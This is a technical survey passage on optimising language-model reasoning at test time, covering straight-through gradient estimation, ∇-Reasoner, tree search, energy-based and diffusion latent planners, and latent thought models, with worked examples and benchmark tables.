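The straight-through estimator gets a gradient from a single chain by using one calculation to choose the token and another to find the slope. For a position with logits v, it sets

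y = onehot(v) + softmax(v/τ) − stop(softmax(v/τ))

Here onehot(v) is a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate. The function stop returns its input unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. In the forward pass, the two softmax terms cancel, so the network receives an ordinary token. In the backward pass, only the first softmax term has a slope, and the gradient passes through as if the network had received probabilities.

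That slope can be wrong even on average. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves where the error comes from in the basic version of the method, which draws tokens at random. The true gradient depends on the difference in score between one token and another. The estimator approximates this difference by taking the slope at the token it drew and extending it in a straight line to the other token.

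A small invented example shows the damage this can do. Code "42" as d = 0 and "45" as d = 1, and let the loss be f(d) = d² − 0.8d. The loss is 0 for "42" and 0.2 for "45", so the optimiser should choose "42". But the slope at 0 is −0.8, which suggests that moving towards "45" would help, while the slope at 1 is 1.2, which suggests moving back. If p is the probability of "45", the average slope is

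(1 − p)(−0.8) + p(1.2) = 2p − 0.8

The correct value is 0.2 for every p. The estimator raises p, the probability of the worse token, when p is below 0.4 and lowers it when p is above 0.4, so the search settles at p = 0.4 instead of p = 0. Drawing more samples does not help.

Liu and colleagues' improved estimator, ReinMax, averages the slopes at the two tokens, which in this example gives exactly 0.2. ReinMax has less bias than straight-through but more noise. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured both methods on a small generative model, and the standard deviation of the gradient estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. REINFORCE has no bias, but Liu and colleagues describe its noise as often prohibitive.

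In a language model, the straight-line estimate may be inaccurate. The network learned from the embeddings of real tokens, and nothing in its training makes the slope at "×" reliably predict what would happen at "+".

### Gradient descent on a written solution

*∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-through estimator to improve written solutions at test time. The method optimises the logits of written tokens, although the paper's subtitle places it in latent space. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from methods that modify hidden states.

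The method starts with a complete draft y and the logits that produced it. It then changes the logits by gradient descent to reduce

L(y) = −λ r(y | x) − log p(y | x)

where r is the score from a separate reward model and λ sets its weight. The second term limits drift by penalising text that the language model finds unlikely. The gradient for a token includes the effect on everything after it, so a bad ending can put pressure on an early choice, something left-to-right decoding cannot do.

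The method does not keep the optimised draft. It uses the new logits to decide only the next token:

1. Draw the next token from the optimised logits.
2. If it matches the token in the draft, accept it and move on.
3. If it differs, have the model write a new ending from that token.
4. Keep the new token and its ending only if the reward model scores the result above the old draft.

In a simplified example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150 per cent. The first draft multiplies 80,000 by 1.5, values the house at $120,000 and calculates a loss of $10,000. The optimiser changes the "×" to "+", which leads the model to add the increase to the original price. A second revision changes the house's value from $120,000 to $200,000, and the solution then reaches the correct profit of $70,000.

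A naive version would run two large models forwards and backwards many times for every token. The method therefore skips tokens where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which removes 89 per cent of the token optimisations. It also reuses old drafts, and reuses gradients while the selected tokens stay the same. After eight drafts, it stops optimising and finishes the answer normally. Without any one of these savings, a single problem often took several hours.

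#### The link to reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues also prove that this kind of descent is, in theory, equivalent to a common form of reinforcement learning. That training looks for a new distribution q over answers that maximises

λ E_q[r(y | x)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over answers drawn from q, and the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the original model p. The best q is proportional to p(y | x) exp(λ r(y | x)). Its negative logarithm is L(y) plus a constant, so the answers with a low loss are those that an ideally trained model would write often. If each small step down the gradient of L also includes the right amount of random noise, the process eventually produces samples from q without any change to the model's weights.

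The proof treats text as a continuous space and assumes the process runs indefinitely. The method takes 20 steps with no noise, using gradients from the straight-through estimator. The theorem is a good reason for choosing this loss, but it does not guarantee that the method's answers resemble those of a trained model.

#### Results and costs

Wang and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 maths models with 7 billion parameters, one tuned to follow instructions, and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. AMC is an American school competition, easier than AIME. Voting and Best-of-N use eight samples, and RAP is a form of tree search.

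| Model | Test | Most probable tokens | Voting | Best-of-8 | RAP | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | MATH500 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | AMC | 33.0 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5, tuned | MATH500 | 71.2 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
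| Qwen2.5, tuned | AMC | 43.0 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5, tuned | AIME 2024 | 5.3 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5, tuned | AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | MATH500 | 40.6 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | AMC | 19.3 | 25.7 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 28.9 |

The large gains are over a single greedy answer, but the gain over Best-of-8 with the same reward model is between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Each MATH500 figure comes from one run, so chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference. The 4.1-point gain on AIME 2024 is five more correct answers in 120 attempts. On AIME 2025, simple voting did better with both Qwen models.

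The rejection step gives better evidence that the gradients are useful. The reward model rejected 29 to 40 per cent of the new drafts, compared with about 66 per cent when the software sampled whole new answers. However, ∇-Reasoner usually restarts from the middle of its best draft so far, so keeping a good beginning could account for part of the difference. The settings also suggest this, because 20 steps of the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of at most 0.01 should move a logit by only about 0.2, far too little to close the gap between 6 and 3 in the pens example. Redrawing the same tokens without the gradient step would be a fairer control.

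How much computation ∇-Reasoner needs depends heavily on the measure used. Wang and colleagues report that it makes up to 40 per cent fewer model calls than voting or Best-of-N, but they count a pass over an entire answer as one call, the same as generating a single token. In a simulated run of 83 AMC problems on eight GPUs, ∇-Reasoner took 152 seconds and Best-of-8 took 136. ∇-Reasoner did about 26 times as much arithmetic but took only slightly longer because GPUs can process a whole draft in parallel. The same amount of arithmetic would be enough for Best-of-N with about 200 samples.

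### What works without differentiating text

Reinforcement learning greatly improves written reasoning despite these difficulties. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and tested them on five mathematics competitions. Average accuracy rose from 10.0 to 21.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.5 to 52.0 per cent for a newer 4-billion-parameter model.

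Training can succeed in a space of 10^470 chains because it starts from a model that already solves some problems. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, across three training algorithms, reinforcement learning changes the model's choices at only a small fraction of token positions. Trainers can also avoid problems that give no signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues used a small network to predict which questions a model would sometimes get right and sometimes wrong, and trained on those. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in about half as many steps.

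Voting and Best-of-N need no training. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested both on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter model. Voting was correct 71.4 per cent of the time. Best-of-8 was correct 72.7 per cent of the time using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. At least one of the eight samples was correct in 79.8 per cent of cases, so in about 7 per cent of cases the model produced a correct answer that the reward model did not select.

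### The limits of tree search

Tree search branches partway through a solution, scores the partial chains and continues the most promising ones. It can abandon a bad beginning and try another, whereas Best-of-N has to discard the whole solution. Yet none of the tree searches Cinquin and colleagues tried beat Best-of-8, and all generated considerably more text. Beam search, which keeps a few leading partial chains at each step, reached 71.9 per cent. A greedy version that always expanded the highest-scoring chain reached only 46.0 per cent.

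The scorer was the weak point. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search uses those early scores to choose which partial solutions to abandon, whereas Best-of-N can be run by scoring only finished solutions. The study covers one model and one scorer, and a better scorer could change the result.

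The token budget is another constraint. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a branch's value by completing it and recording the outcome. An 8-billion-parameter model failed to finish any candidate answer on 74 per cent of MATH500 problems with 3,000 tokens per problem, and on 31 per cent with 10,000.

They also tested a method that needs less compute and merges branches with similar meanings, which directly addresses the problem that one idea can be worded in many ways. It found first answers quickly but used only about 2,000 tokens, however many were available. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 1,308 of 1,319 searches on GSM8K ended because no branches remained. The merging had apparently treated different ideas as the same one and permanently discarded them.

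Zhang, Zhou and colleagues deal with rewording without deleting anything. Standard Monte Carlo tree search chooses the branch a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(log N / n(a))

where Q(a) is the average reward, N the number of visits to the parent, n(a) the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected branches. A reworded copy of a familiar plan starts with a low count and so receives the same bonus as a new idea. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior idea comes in m equivalent wordings, the search eventually loses m times as much reward as it would with shared counts.

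The method replaces n(a) with an estimate of how familiar the model's hidden states are, so it searches through text but uses vectors to recognise repetition. With the trained model held fixed, this raised average accuracy on the five competitions by 3.8 and 2.7 points over standard tree search. The gain was only about half a point on question answering with document retrieval, where the trees had fewer real alternatives, with 1.8 effective branches at the first level compared with 4.1 in mathematics.

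*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field and finds that search helps most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. On open-ended tasks, search adds little to ordinary decoding. When the scorer tracks correctness poorly, more search can lower accuracy, because it is more likely to find wrong answers that the scorer rates highly. Searching over vectors instead of text would provide the gradients that text lacks, but it would not improve the scorer.

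## Refining a whole latent trajectory with an energy function

The tree searches above relied on scorers that were inaccurate on unfinished solutions. Energy-based methods train a scorer specifically for the search. An energy function E(x, z) takes a problem x and a candidate z and returns one number, which should be low if z fits x and high otherwise. When z is a latent trajectory, the gradient of E shows how to adjust all its steps at once, so a fault in a late step can lead to changes in earlier ones.

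### Moving downhill, with and without noise

Energy minimisation starts from a guess, often random numbers, and repeats one update:

z^(k+1) = z^(k) − η ∇E(x, z^(k))

Here η is the step size, k counts optimisation iterations, and the gradient is taken with respect to z. Suppose z is a single number and the energy is (z² − 1)² + 0.2z, an invented example with two valleys. The valley near z = −1 has an energy of about −0.2 and the one near z = 1 has an energy of about 0.2. If the search starts at z = 0.5, the slope is −1.3, so a step of size 0.1 moves it to 0.63. It continues to the valley near 1 and stops there, although the valley near −1 is lower.

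Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each step, which lets the search climb out of a valley:

z^(k+1) = z^(k) − η ∇E(x, z^(k)) + √(2η) ε^(k)

where each ε^(k) is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve. With small steps and enough time, the search visits each point with a probability proportional to exp(−E). In the example, the bottom of the lower valley is then exp(0.4), or about 1.5, times as probable as the bottom of the other. Turning exp(−E) into actual probabilities would require its total over every possible z, which no one can compute for long vectors. The update needs only the slope of E, so it never uses that total. The guarantee holds only in the long run, however, and the methods below take between two and 50 steps.

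### Checking an answer instead of producing it

Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, presented reasoning as descent on a learned energy. Their method, IREM, optimises the answer y itself, with no latent steps in between. During training it starts from random numbers, takes five steps downhill and compares the result with the correct answer:

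L = ‖y^(5) − y‖²

Training on this loss shapes the energy function so that descending it leads towards the right answer. But a search of only five steps may stop far from the minimum, and the energy function may be wrong in regions that a longer search would reach. Du and colleagues therefore store the end points of earlier searches in a replay buffer and start some new searches from them. This reduced the squared error on shortest-path problems from 0.0491 to 0.0287. Backpropagating through only the last step cut memory use to about a third without increasing the error.

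IREM outperformed the alternatives on problems harder than those in its training data. After training on graphs of up to 10 nodes, it found shortest paths in graphs of 15 nodes with an error of 0.046, compared with 0.108 for the best alternative. When adding vectors with unusually large numbers, its error was 0.002, compared with 0.158. When inverting difficult matrices, the errors were almost the same, at 0.208 for IREM and 0.212 for the best alternative.

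The theoretical case for the method is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Du and colleagues use 3-SAT, a logic problem in which each clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to set the variables so that every clause holds. A short program can count the clauses that a proposed setting violates, so a small network could represent that count as an energy. Finding a setting that violates none appears far harder, and according to a widely used conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it takes exponential time in the worst case. If the conjecture is true, a network that produced the solution in one pass would have to be exponentially large.

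This argument is about representing the energy, not how quickly a search can minimise it. Du and colleagues accept that finding the minimum would take about as much computation as solving the problem in other ways, but they hope a network trained on short searches can run longer ones when a problem is hard. Their example is also difficult for gradient descent, because the number of violated clauses is a whole number and, like written text, has no slope. A trained network can give a smooth approximation, but its slopes may lead to settings that violate many clauses. Du and colleagues list problems with discrete answers among the method's weaknesses. A later method, in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, did better than IREM on several tasks and could handle Sudoku.

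Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, brought this kind of training to language models. For each next token, their model starts with a random guess at the probabilities and improves the guess by descending the energy. Training backpropagates the prediction error through the whole descent, which requires gradients of gradients. To give the energy a useful shape away from the shortest route, they add a replay buffer and Langevin noise, and randomly vary the size and number of steps.

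They tested these choices on a bracket-matching task using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The figures are percentage reductions in perplexity from extra computation. "Selection" means producing several predictions and keeping the one with the lowest energy.

| Training | More steps | More steps and selection |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.2 | 18.7 |
| No Langevin noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
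| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.5 | 0.2 |

Varying the step size was essential. Noise helped slightly when the model could choose among several predictions, but a single prediction improved much more without it.

The energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary transformer on its training corpus (33.4 against 31.4) but better perplexity on three of four other tests, including the text of GSM8K problems (43.3 against 49.6). Gladstone and colleagues report perplexity because their models were too small to solve many of the problems. They expect an advantage at the scale of modern models, which train on about a thousand times as much data, but that is a long extrapolation. Their descent refines one token prediction at a time, so it does not plan a sequence of reasoning steps.

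### An energy for the steps and the path between them

An energy for a whole chain of latent thoughts can score each thought, each transition and the overall shape of the path. If an encoder turns the problem into a vector h_x, one such energy is

E(h_x, z) = Σ e(h_x, z_t) + Σ c(z_t, z_(t+1)) + λ/(T − 1) Σ ‖z_(t+1) − z_t‖²

The first sum runs over the T thoughts and the other two over the T − 1 transitions. The small network e scores how well a thought fits the problem, and c scores whether one thought plausibly follows another. The last term, which needs no network, makes the path smooth by penalising long jumps.

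In a trajectory of three one-number thoughts, z = (0, 0.4, 1.0), the jumps are 0.4 and 0.6. With λ set to 1, the smoothness penalty is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. Its slope at the middle thought is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so one step of size 0.1 moves that thought from 0.4 to 0.42. If the two ends stay fixed, further steps take it to 0.5, halfway between them.

If the ends can move too, the penalty is lowest when all three thoughts are identical. So the other two terms have to keep the thoughts apart, or the trajectory could collapse, as the vectors did in Wei and colleagues' failed Coconut models.

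A small experimental planner uses this three-part energy on trajectories of eight vectors, each with 64 numbers. An encoder and a decoder first learn to answer problems through h_x. Contrastive training lowers the energy of good trajectories and raises the energy of hard negatives, which are bad trajectories that resemble good ones. To solve a new problem, the planner takes 50 steps of gradient descent or Langevin dynamics, and the decoder reads the answer from the last vector, z_8.

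Planning made the results on logic formulas much worse. Decoding straight from h_x satisfied about 95 per cent of clauses, while decoding from z_8 satisfied about 56 per cent. If each clause has three conditions, a random setting of the variables would satisfy 87.5 per cent on average, because it violates a clause only when all three conditions fail, which happens one time in eight. Either the decoder produced systematically bad settings, or the 56 per cent measures something other than the share of three-condition clauses satisfied.

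The proposed explanation is that the vectors drift during planning. The decoder was trained to read h_x, but after planning it receives z_8, which lies outside the region covered in its training. This would explain the low score, but perhaps not how the vectors got there. During the 50 steps, the energy fell steadily while the share of satisfied clauses stayed flat. If planning cut the score from 95 to 56 per cent but the score stayed flat across the steps, most of the drop must already have been present at the first step.

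The settings also suggest this. The planner limits the length of each gradient to 1 and uses a step size of 0.01, so 50 steps can move a vector by at most 0.5, apart from a little noise. A vector of 64 numbers, each around 1 in size, has a length of about 8. The trajectory may therefore have started in an unfamiliar region of latent space and hardly moved. Decoding the trajectory before any descent would test this.

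The other two tasks show problems with the energy itself. On graph problems, the energy fell smoothly, but every method scored between 0 and 3 per cent, so there were almost no successes for a lower energy to predict. On arithmetic, the energy barely varied, and its correlation with the error in the answer was 0.073, which means it accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in error.

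Two remedies have been proposed, although the main experiments used neither and full-scale tests were still to come. Dual-path training would train the decoder on both h_x and the planned z_8. Latent anchoring would add a penalty for moving away from the encoder's output:

E_anchored = E + μ ‖z_T − h_x‖²

A very large μ would bring z_8 back to h_x and the score back to about 95 per cent, but planning would then contribute nothing. Dual-path training would let the decoder read planned vectors without improving them. Planning can beat 95 per cent only if lower energy corresponds to better answers.

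### Training on the vectors the search will produce

*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) avoids part of this mismatch by using the same descent in training and at test time. Its planner controls a simulated robot arm that moves a cube to a target. The planner encodes each state as 128 numbers, and its energy function scores 80 future states together, given the goal and how soon the arm should reach it.

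In training, they add noise to the encoded states of a recorded movement and run two steps of descent. After each step, the loss penalises the distance from the original states. The energy function therefore gets corrections in the regions that the search passes through. A small network P, the projector, also moves the vectors back towards the region that real states occupy:

z^(k+1) = P(z^(k) − η ∇E(z^(k)))

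When Vélez García and colleagues trained the planner without the projector, its success rate fell from 98 to 50 per cent. They attribute the fall to energy gradients that push the vectors away from valid states. The projector is also trained on the denoising loss, so it may do some of the refining as well as prevent drift. A run with the projector but no energy gradient would separate the two effects.

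With a narrow set of expert demonstrations, the planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the best alternative 68 per cent. When the demonstrations were more varied and less skilful, the planner succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the best alternative 99 per cent. These results came from selection as well as descent. The planner refines 768 candidates at once, keeps the five with the lowest energy and chooses one of them, with a slight preference for faster plans. It then performs one action and plans again.

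When the planner trained on expert demonstrations performed 16 actions before replanning, its success rate fell to 10 per cent. Its plans were evidently much more reliable over the first few moves than further ahead. A robot can correct its plan using the new observation it gets after every action, but a language model that reads a finished latent trajectory gets no new observations to correct it with.

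*Energy-Based Reasoners* (November 2026) uses descent on a learned energy to solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Here too, the training covers the latent states that the search visits, and it uses several different descent trajectories, intended to help the search settle on one solution.

#### Refining the latent thoughts of a language model

*Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds Langevin steps to an existing method, SoftCoT. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model produces a few latent thoughts, and a learned projection maps them into the input space of a larger model, whose weights stay fixed. The new method refines the projected vectors in three Langevin steps, using a small energy network. The larger model then takes the refined vectors as input and writes its reasoning and answer in text. The training loss includes the larger model's error on that text,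 so the energy network learns which refined vectors the larger model can use.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the larger model, energy refinement raised accuracy on GSM8K from 81.0 per cent with SoftCoT to 85.3. The advantage disappeared with voting over ten solutions, where SoftCoT scored 90.6 per cent, SoftCoT with refinement 90.5, and ordinary written chains with no latent thoughts 90.4. On this test, refinement provided some of the benefit of voting without generating ten solutions. One stronger result came on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, where Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters improved from 75.0 to 86.0 per cent with one solution and from 80.6 to 88.2 with ten.

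The published training loss has an apparent error. In simplified notation, it is

L = max(0, E(negative) − E(positive) + m)

where m is a margin. Suppose m is 1, the good example has an energy of 2 and the bad one an energy of 5, which is the right order. The loss is then 4. If the energies are the other way round, the loss is zero, so the formula rewards the wrong ranking. It may be a misprint, since the accompanying explanation describes the opposite. If the code follows the formula, the gains must have another cause, and the projection, which learns at the same time as the energy network, is one candidate. Running the finished system with the three Langevin steps switched off would show how much they contribute.

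### Refining thoughts by removing noise

Diffusion methods also start from random vectors and improve them step by step, but they learn the direction of each step instead of an energy function. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for mathematics, programming and number puzzles.

The first stage builds a latent space from written solutions. An encoder learns to compress each sentence of a solution into a block of vectors from which a decoder can recover the sentence. Both are language models, and the decoder's weights stay fixed. Together they form a variational autoencoder, which represents each sentence as a small cloud of points so that nearby vectors have similar meanings. Kang and colleagues also add noise to the vectors and replace 30 per cent of the encoder's input tokens at random, so the encoder learns blocks that the decoder can still read when they are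 imprecise.

A second model learns to produce such blocks from noise by flow matching. If z_0 is the correct block and ε is random noise, the points between them are

z_s = (1 − s) z_0 + s ε, for s between 0 and 1

and the model learns to predict the velocity ε − z_0 from the question and the noisy block z_s. Suppose a block were the single number 2 and the noise were −1. The velocity would be −3, and a step of 0.1 towards the clean end would move the value from −1 to −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. Ten such steps would reach 2. When it solves a new problem, the model does not know the target and can only predict an average over the plausible ones. The prediction becomes more definite as the noise decreases, so the path may bend and more steps help. Doubling the number of steps from 5 to 10 raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 11.7 points, and going from 10 to 50 added another 9.8.

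The velocity is known for every training example at every noise level, so training does not have to differentiate through a search. The method also allows revision, as in a puzzle where the task was to make 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25. Decoded early on, the block contained "43 + 8 = 51, 54 − 24 = 30, 51 + 30 = 81", which reaches 81 but uses 8 and 24, which were not available. Later it contained 43 + 9 = 52 and 54 − 25 = 29, and finally 52 + 29 = 81.

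The table compares *LaDiR* with models trained on the same data to write out their reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers with a single attempt.

| Base model | Test | Written | *LaDiR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GSM8K | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MATH | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | MBPP (programming) | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.5 | 84.2 |
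| Llama, 8 billion | Countdown, four numbers | 46.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Countdown, five numbers | 8.9 | 38.5 |

The largest gains are on Countdown, the number puzzle in which an early choice can make the target unreachable. Revising several steps together seems to matter more there than using latent vectors. LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size that fills in written tokens in parallel, scored 34.4 per cent on the five-number version. A small diffusion model built specifically for the puzzle scored 46.6 per cent, beating *LaDiR*.

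*LaDiR* also revises only one sentence at a time and cannot return to a block once it has finished it. Its multimodal successor, *Uni-LaDiR* (2026), also works through its blocks in sequence, whereas *LaDi-RL* (2026) puts a short solution into a single block and refines all of it together.

#### Drift without an energy

Generating blocks in order also creates a mismatch between training and use. In the first stage of training, *LaDiR* predicts each block from correct encodings of the earlier ones, but on a new problem it must rely on blocks it has just generated. Kang and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the model generates the whole sequence itself and training uses the error in the final answer to adjust every block. Without this stage, average accuracy on the seven mathematics tests fell from 43.5 to 27.9 per cent, far below the figure of about 41 per cent for written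 chains. No energy function was used to move these vectors, so the drop is further evidence that mismatch alone can sharply reduce accuracy, even with a good latent space.

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, measured the mismatch more directly. Their method, FLaRe, represents a whole solution as eight vectors of 512 numbers and refines all eight together in 20 steps. They obtained one answer directly from the refined vectors and another from written steps that a separate decoder generated from the same vectors. With a basic version of the method, 47.1 per cent of direct answers to GSM8K problems were correct, compared with 53.2 per cent of decoded answers. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a slightly misplaced vector into a well-formed solution, whereas answering directly involves no such correction.

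A more detailed latent space reduced accuracy. With 32 vectors instead of 8, the decoder could exactly reproduce 99.4 per cent of written solutions, up from 96.8 per cent, but direct accuracy fell from 47.1 to 25.4 per cent. Each extra detail stored in the vectors is one more that the model must generate correctly from the question. Across 66 autoencoders, exact reproduction and decoded accuracy had a correlation of −0.12.

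Direct accuracy was 46.3 per cent when the encoder received only the equations from each solution, compared with 40.9 per cent when it received full sentences, although the decoder produced full sentences in both cases. A latent space built from equations alone leaves out most of the variation in wording that hampers a search over text.

Ouali and colleagues also train the direct reader on both the imperfect vectors the model generates and noisy versions of correct ones. This is similar to the dual-path training proposed for the three-part energy. With these and other changes, including a final round of training on solutions with correct answers, FLaRe reached 97 per cent of the accuracy of written chains on arithmetic problems in a quarter of the time.

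Unlike diffusion, an energy function gives the finished trajectory a score. *LaDiR* solved 84.8 per cent of GSM8K problems with one attempt and 93.7 per cent at least once in 100 attempts, but its velocities do not show which attempt is correct. An energy function could rank the attempts as well as refine them, provided that lower-energy trajectories are more likely to give correct answers.

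## Latent vectors that plan the written reasoning

A language model can rate a solution without a separate energy function, because it already gives every text a probability. Some models use this probability to search for latent vectors that serve as a plan, from which a decoder writes the reasoning.

### Making the text depend on the vectors

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, built language models in which a set of vectors z guides a whole passage of text. The model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over z before it has seen any text. Here the prior is a standard bell curve for each number in z. The decoder then writes the text x one token at a time:

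p(x | z) = Π p(x_n | z, x_(n−256), …, x_(n−1)), multiplied over all tokens n

The decoder predicts each token from the vectors z and the previous 256 tokens. Passages can be 1,024 tokens long, so a token near the end cannot attend directly to the beginning. An ordinary decoder could attend that far back and would gain little from using z. The short window makes z the easiest route for information that must hold across the whole passage, such as its topic or plan. Information can still travel through the decoder's layers, because each layer attends to hidden states that already contain information from up to 256 tokens earlier. With 12 layers, it can travel the full length of the passage.

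Unlike the latent trajectories described so far, these vectors have no order in time. None represents a first or second step, and the decoder can read them all from the first token onwards.

### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each text averaged over every possible z, but no one can compute that average for long vectors. Kong and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

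ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

p(z) is the prior, and q gives each number in z a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ fitted to this one text. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives the text when z is drawn from q, so it rises when the vectors help to predict the text. The second term measures how far q has moved from the prior, and so penalises the information that the vectors take from the text.

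For a single number, the price is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1, q is the same as the prior and the KL penalty is zero. Moving to μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 increases the penalty to 0.82. The move is worthwhile only if it raises the average log-probability of the text by more than 0.82, which amounts to making the text about 2.3 times as probable.

The gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)), where p(z | x) is the exact distribution of the vectors given the text. Raising the ELBO by changing q therefore brings q closer to that exact distribution.

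For each passage, training first fits μ and σ with 16 gradient steps at a high learning rate of about 0.3. It then updates the decoder's weights, which all passages share, with one step at a much lower rate of 0.0004. To answer a prompt, the model runs the same fitting procedure on the prompt and writes the continuation from the resulting vectors.

Training a second network to predict μ and σ from the text, as the autoencoder in *LaDiR* does, would take less computation. Kong and colleagues tried this and got posterior collapse, in which q stays close to the prior and the vectors carry almost no information. The model then wrote repetitive text. They think this happened because the easiest way to improve the ELBO was to reduce the KL penalty to zero.

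The largest of the main models has 76 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 3.05 on web text, compared with about 11.5 for GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million. But it fits its vectors in 64 steps, and its training takes about six times as much arithmetic per token. The text it generated from vectors drawn from the prior also scored worse than GPT-2 Large's, with a perplexity of 87.1 against 60.4 when measured by a larger GPT-2 model.

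Another experiment suggests that the vectors store most of a passage's exact wording as well as a plan for it. The researchers reconstructed passages from the vectors of a 12-layer model, adding one layer's vectors at a time. Accuracy reached about 65 per cent with the first eight layers and more than 95 per cent with ten.

### Writing a solution and refitting the vectors

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, adapted this design to word problems and made two main changes. The first is a learned prior. A small network U turns 64 vectors of random noise ε into 64 latent vectors:

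z = U(ε)

The search adjusts ε instead of z, so the decoder receives only vectors that U can produce. The KL term keeps ε close to the kind of noise that U usually receives. Together, these two constraints should limit drift, much as the projector does in Vélez García and colleagues' planner. Kong and colleagues call the learned prior critical, but they report no run without it.

The second change is a loop that revises the plan after each attempt. For a question x, it works as follows:

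1. Fit the noise to the question alone, which gives ε^(0).
2. Write a solution y^(k) from the question and the vectors U(ε^(k−1)).
3. Refit the noise to the question and y^(k) together, using 16 gradient steps on the ELBO. This gives ε^(k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30 rounds, keep the solution with the highest likelihood, and read the answer from it.

The table compares the model, which has 200 million parameters, with larger models trained on the same problems. MultiArith is a set of 600 problems that require several arithmetic operations, and MarCos is another latent reasoning method. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

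| Method | Parameters | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains | 0.5 billion | 20.3 | 27.9 | 41.5 |
| Written chains | 3 billion | 22.7 | 27.3 | 50.2 |
| MarCos | 2 billion | 24.1 | 27.8 | 42.3 |
| Rethinking, 1 round | 0.2 billion | 25.9 | 47.4 | 63.0 |
| Rethinking, 30 rounds | 0.2 billion | 31.5 | 51.5 | 68.0 |

### How much the comparison proves

The figures for the larger models come from *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MarCos. Every model in the table started from random weights and was trained only on 385,000 word problems with short solutions in equations. This keeps knowledge from pretraining out of the comparison, but it also removes most of the advantage of size, so beating a model 15 times larger means little here. A written-chain model with six times as many parameters scored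 only 2.4 points higher on GSM8K, and Coconut's accuracy fell from 15.3 to 10.0 per cent when it was made larger.

Pretraining makes a much bigger difference. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on written chains, and it scored 41.6 per cent on GSM8K, 71.9 on SVAMP and 88.3 on MultiArith, all well above the 30-round model's scores.

At least one of the copied figures is also out of date. *Inference-Time Rethinking* reports 2.55 per cent for CODI on GSM8K at 0.5 billion parameters, but the May 2026 version of the MarCos paper reports 16.07 per cent. The same method ranks first with either figure.

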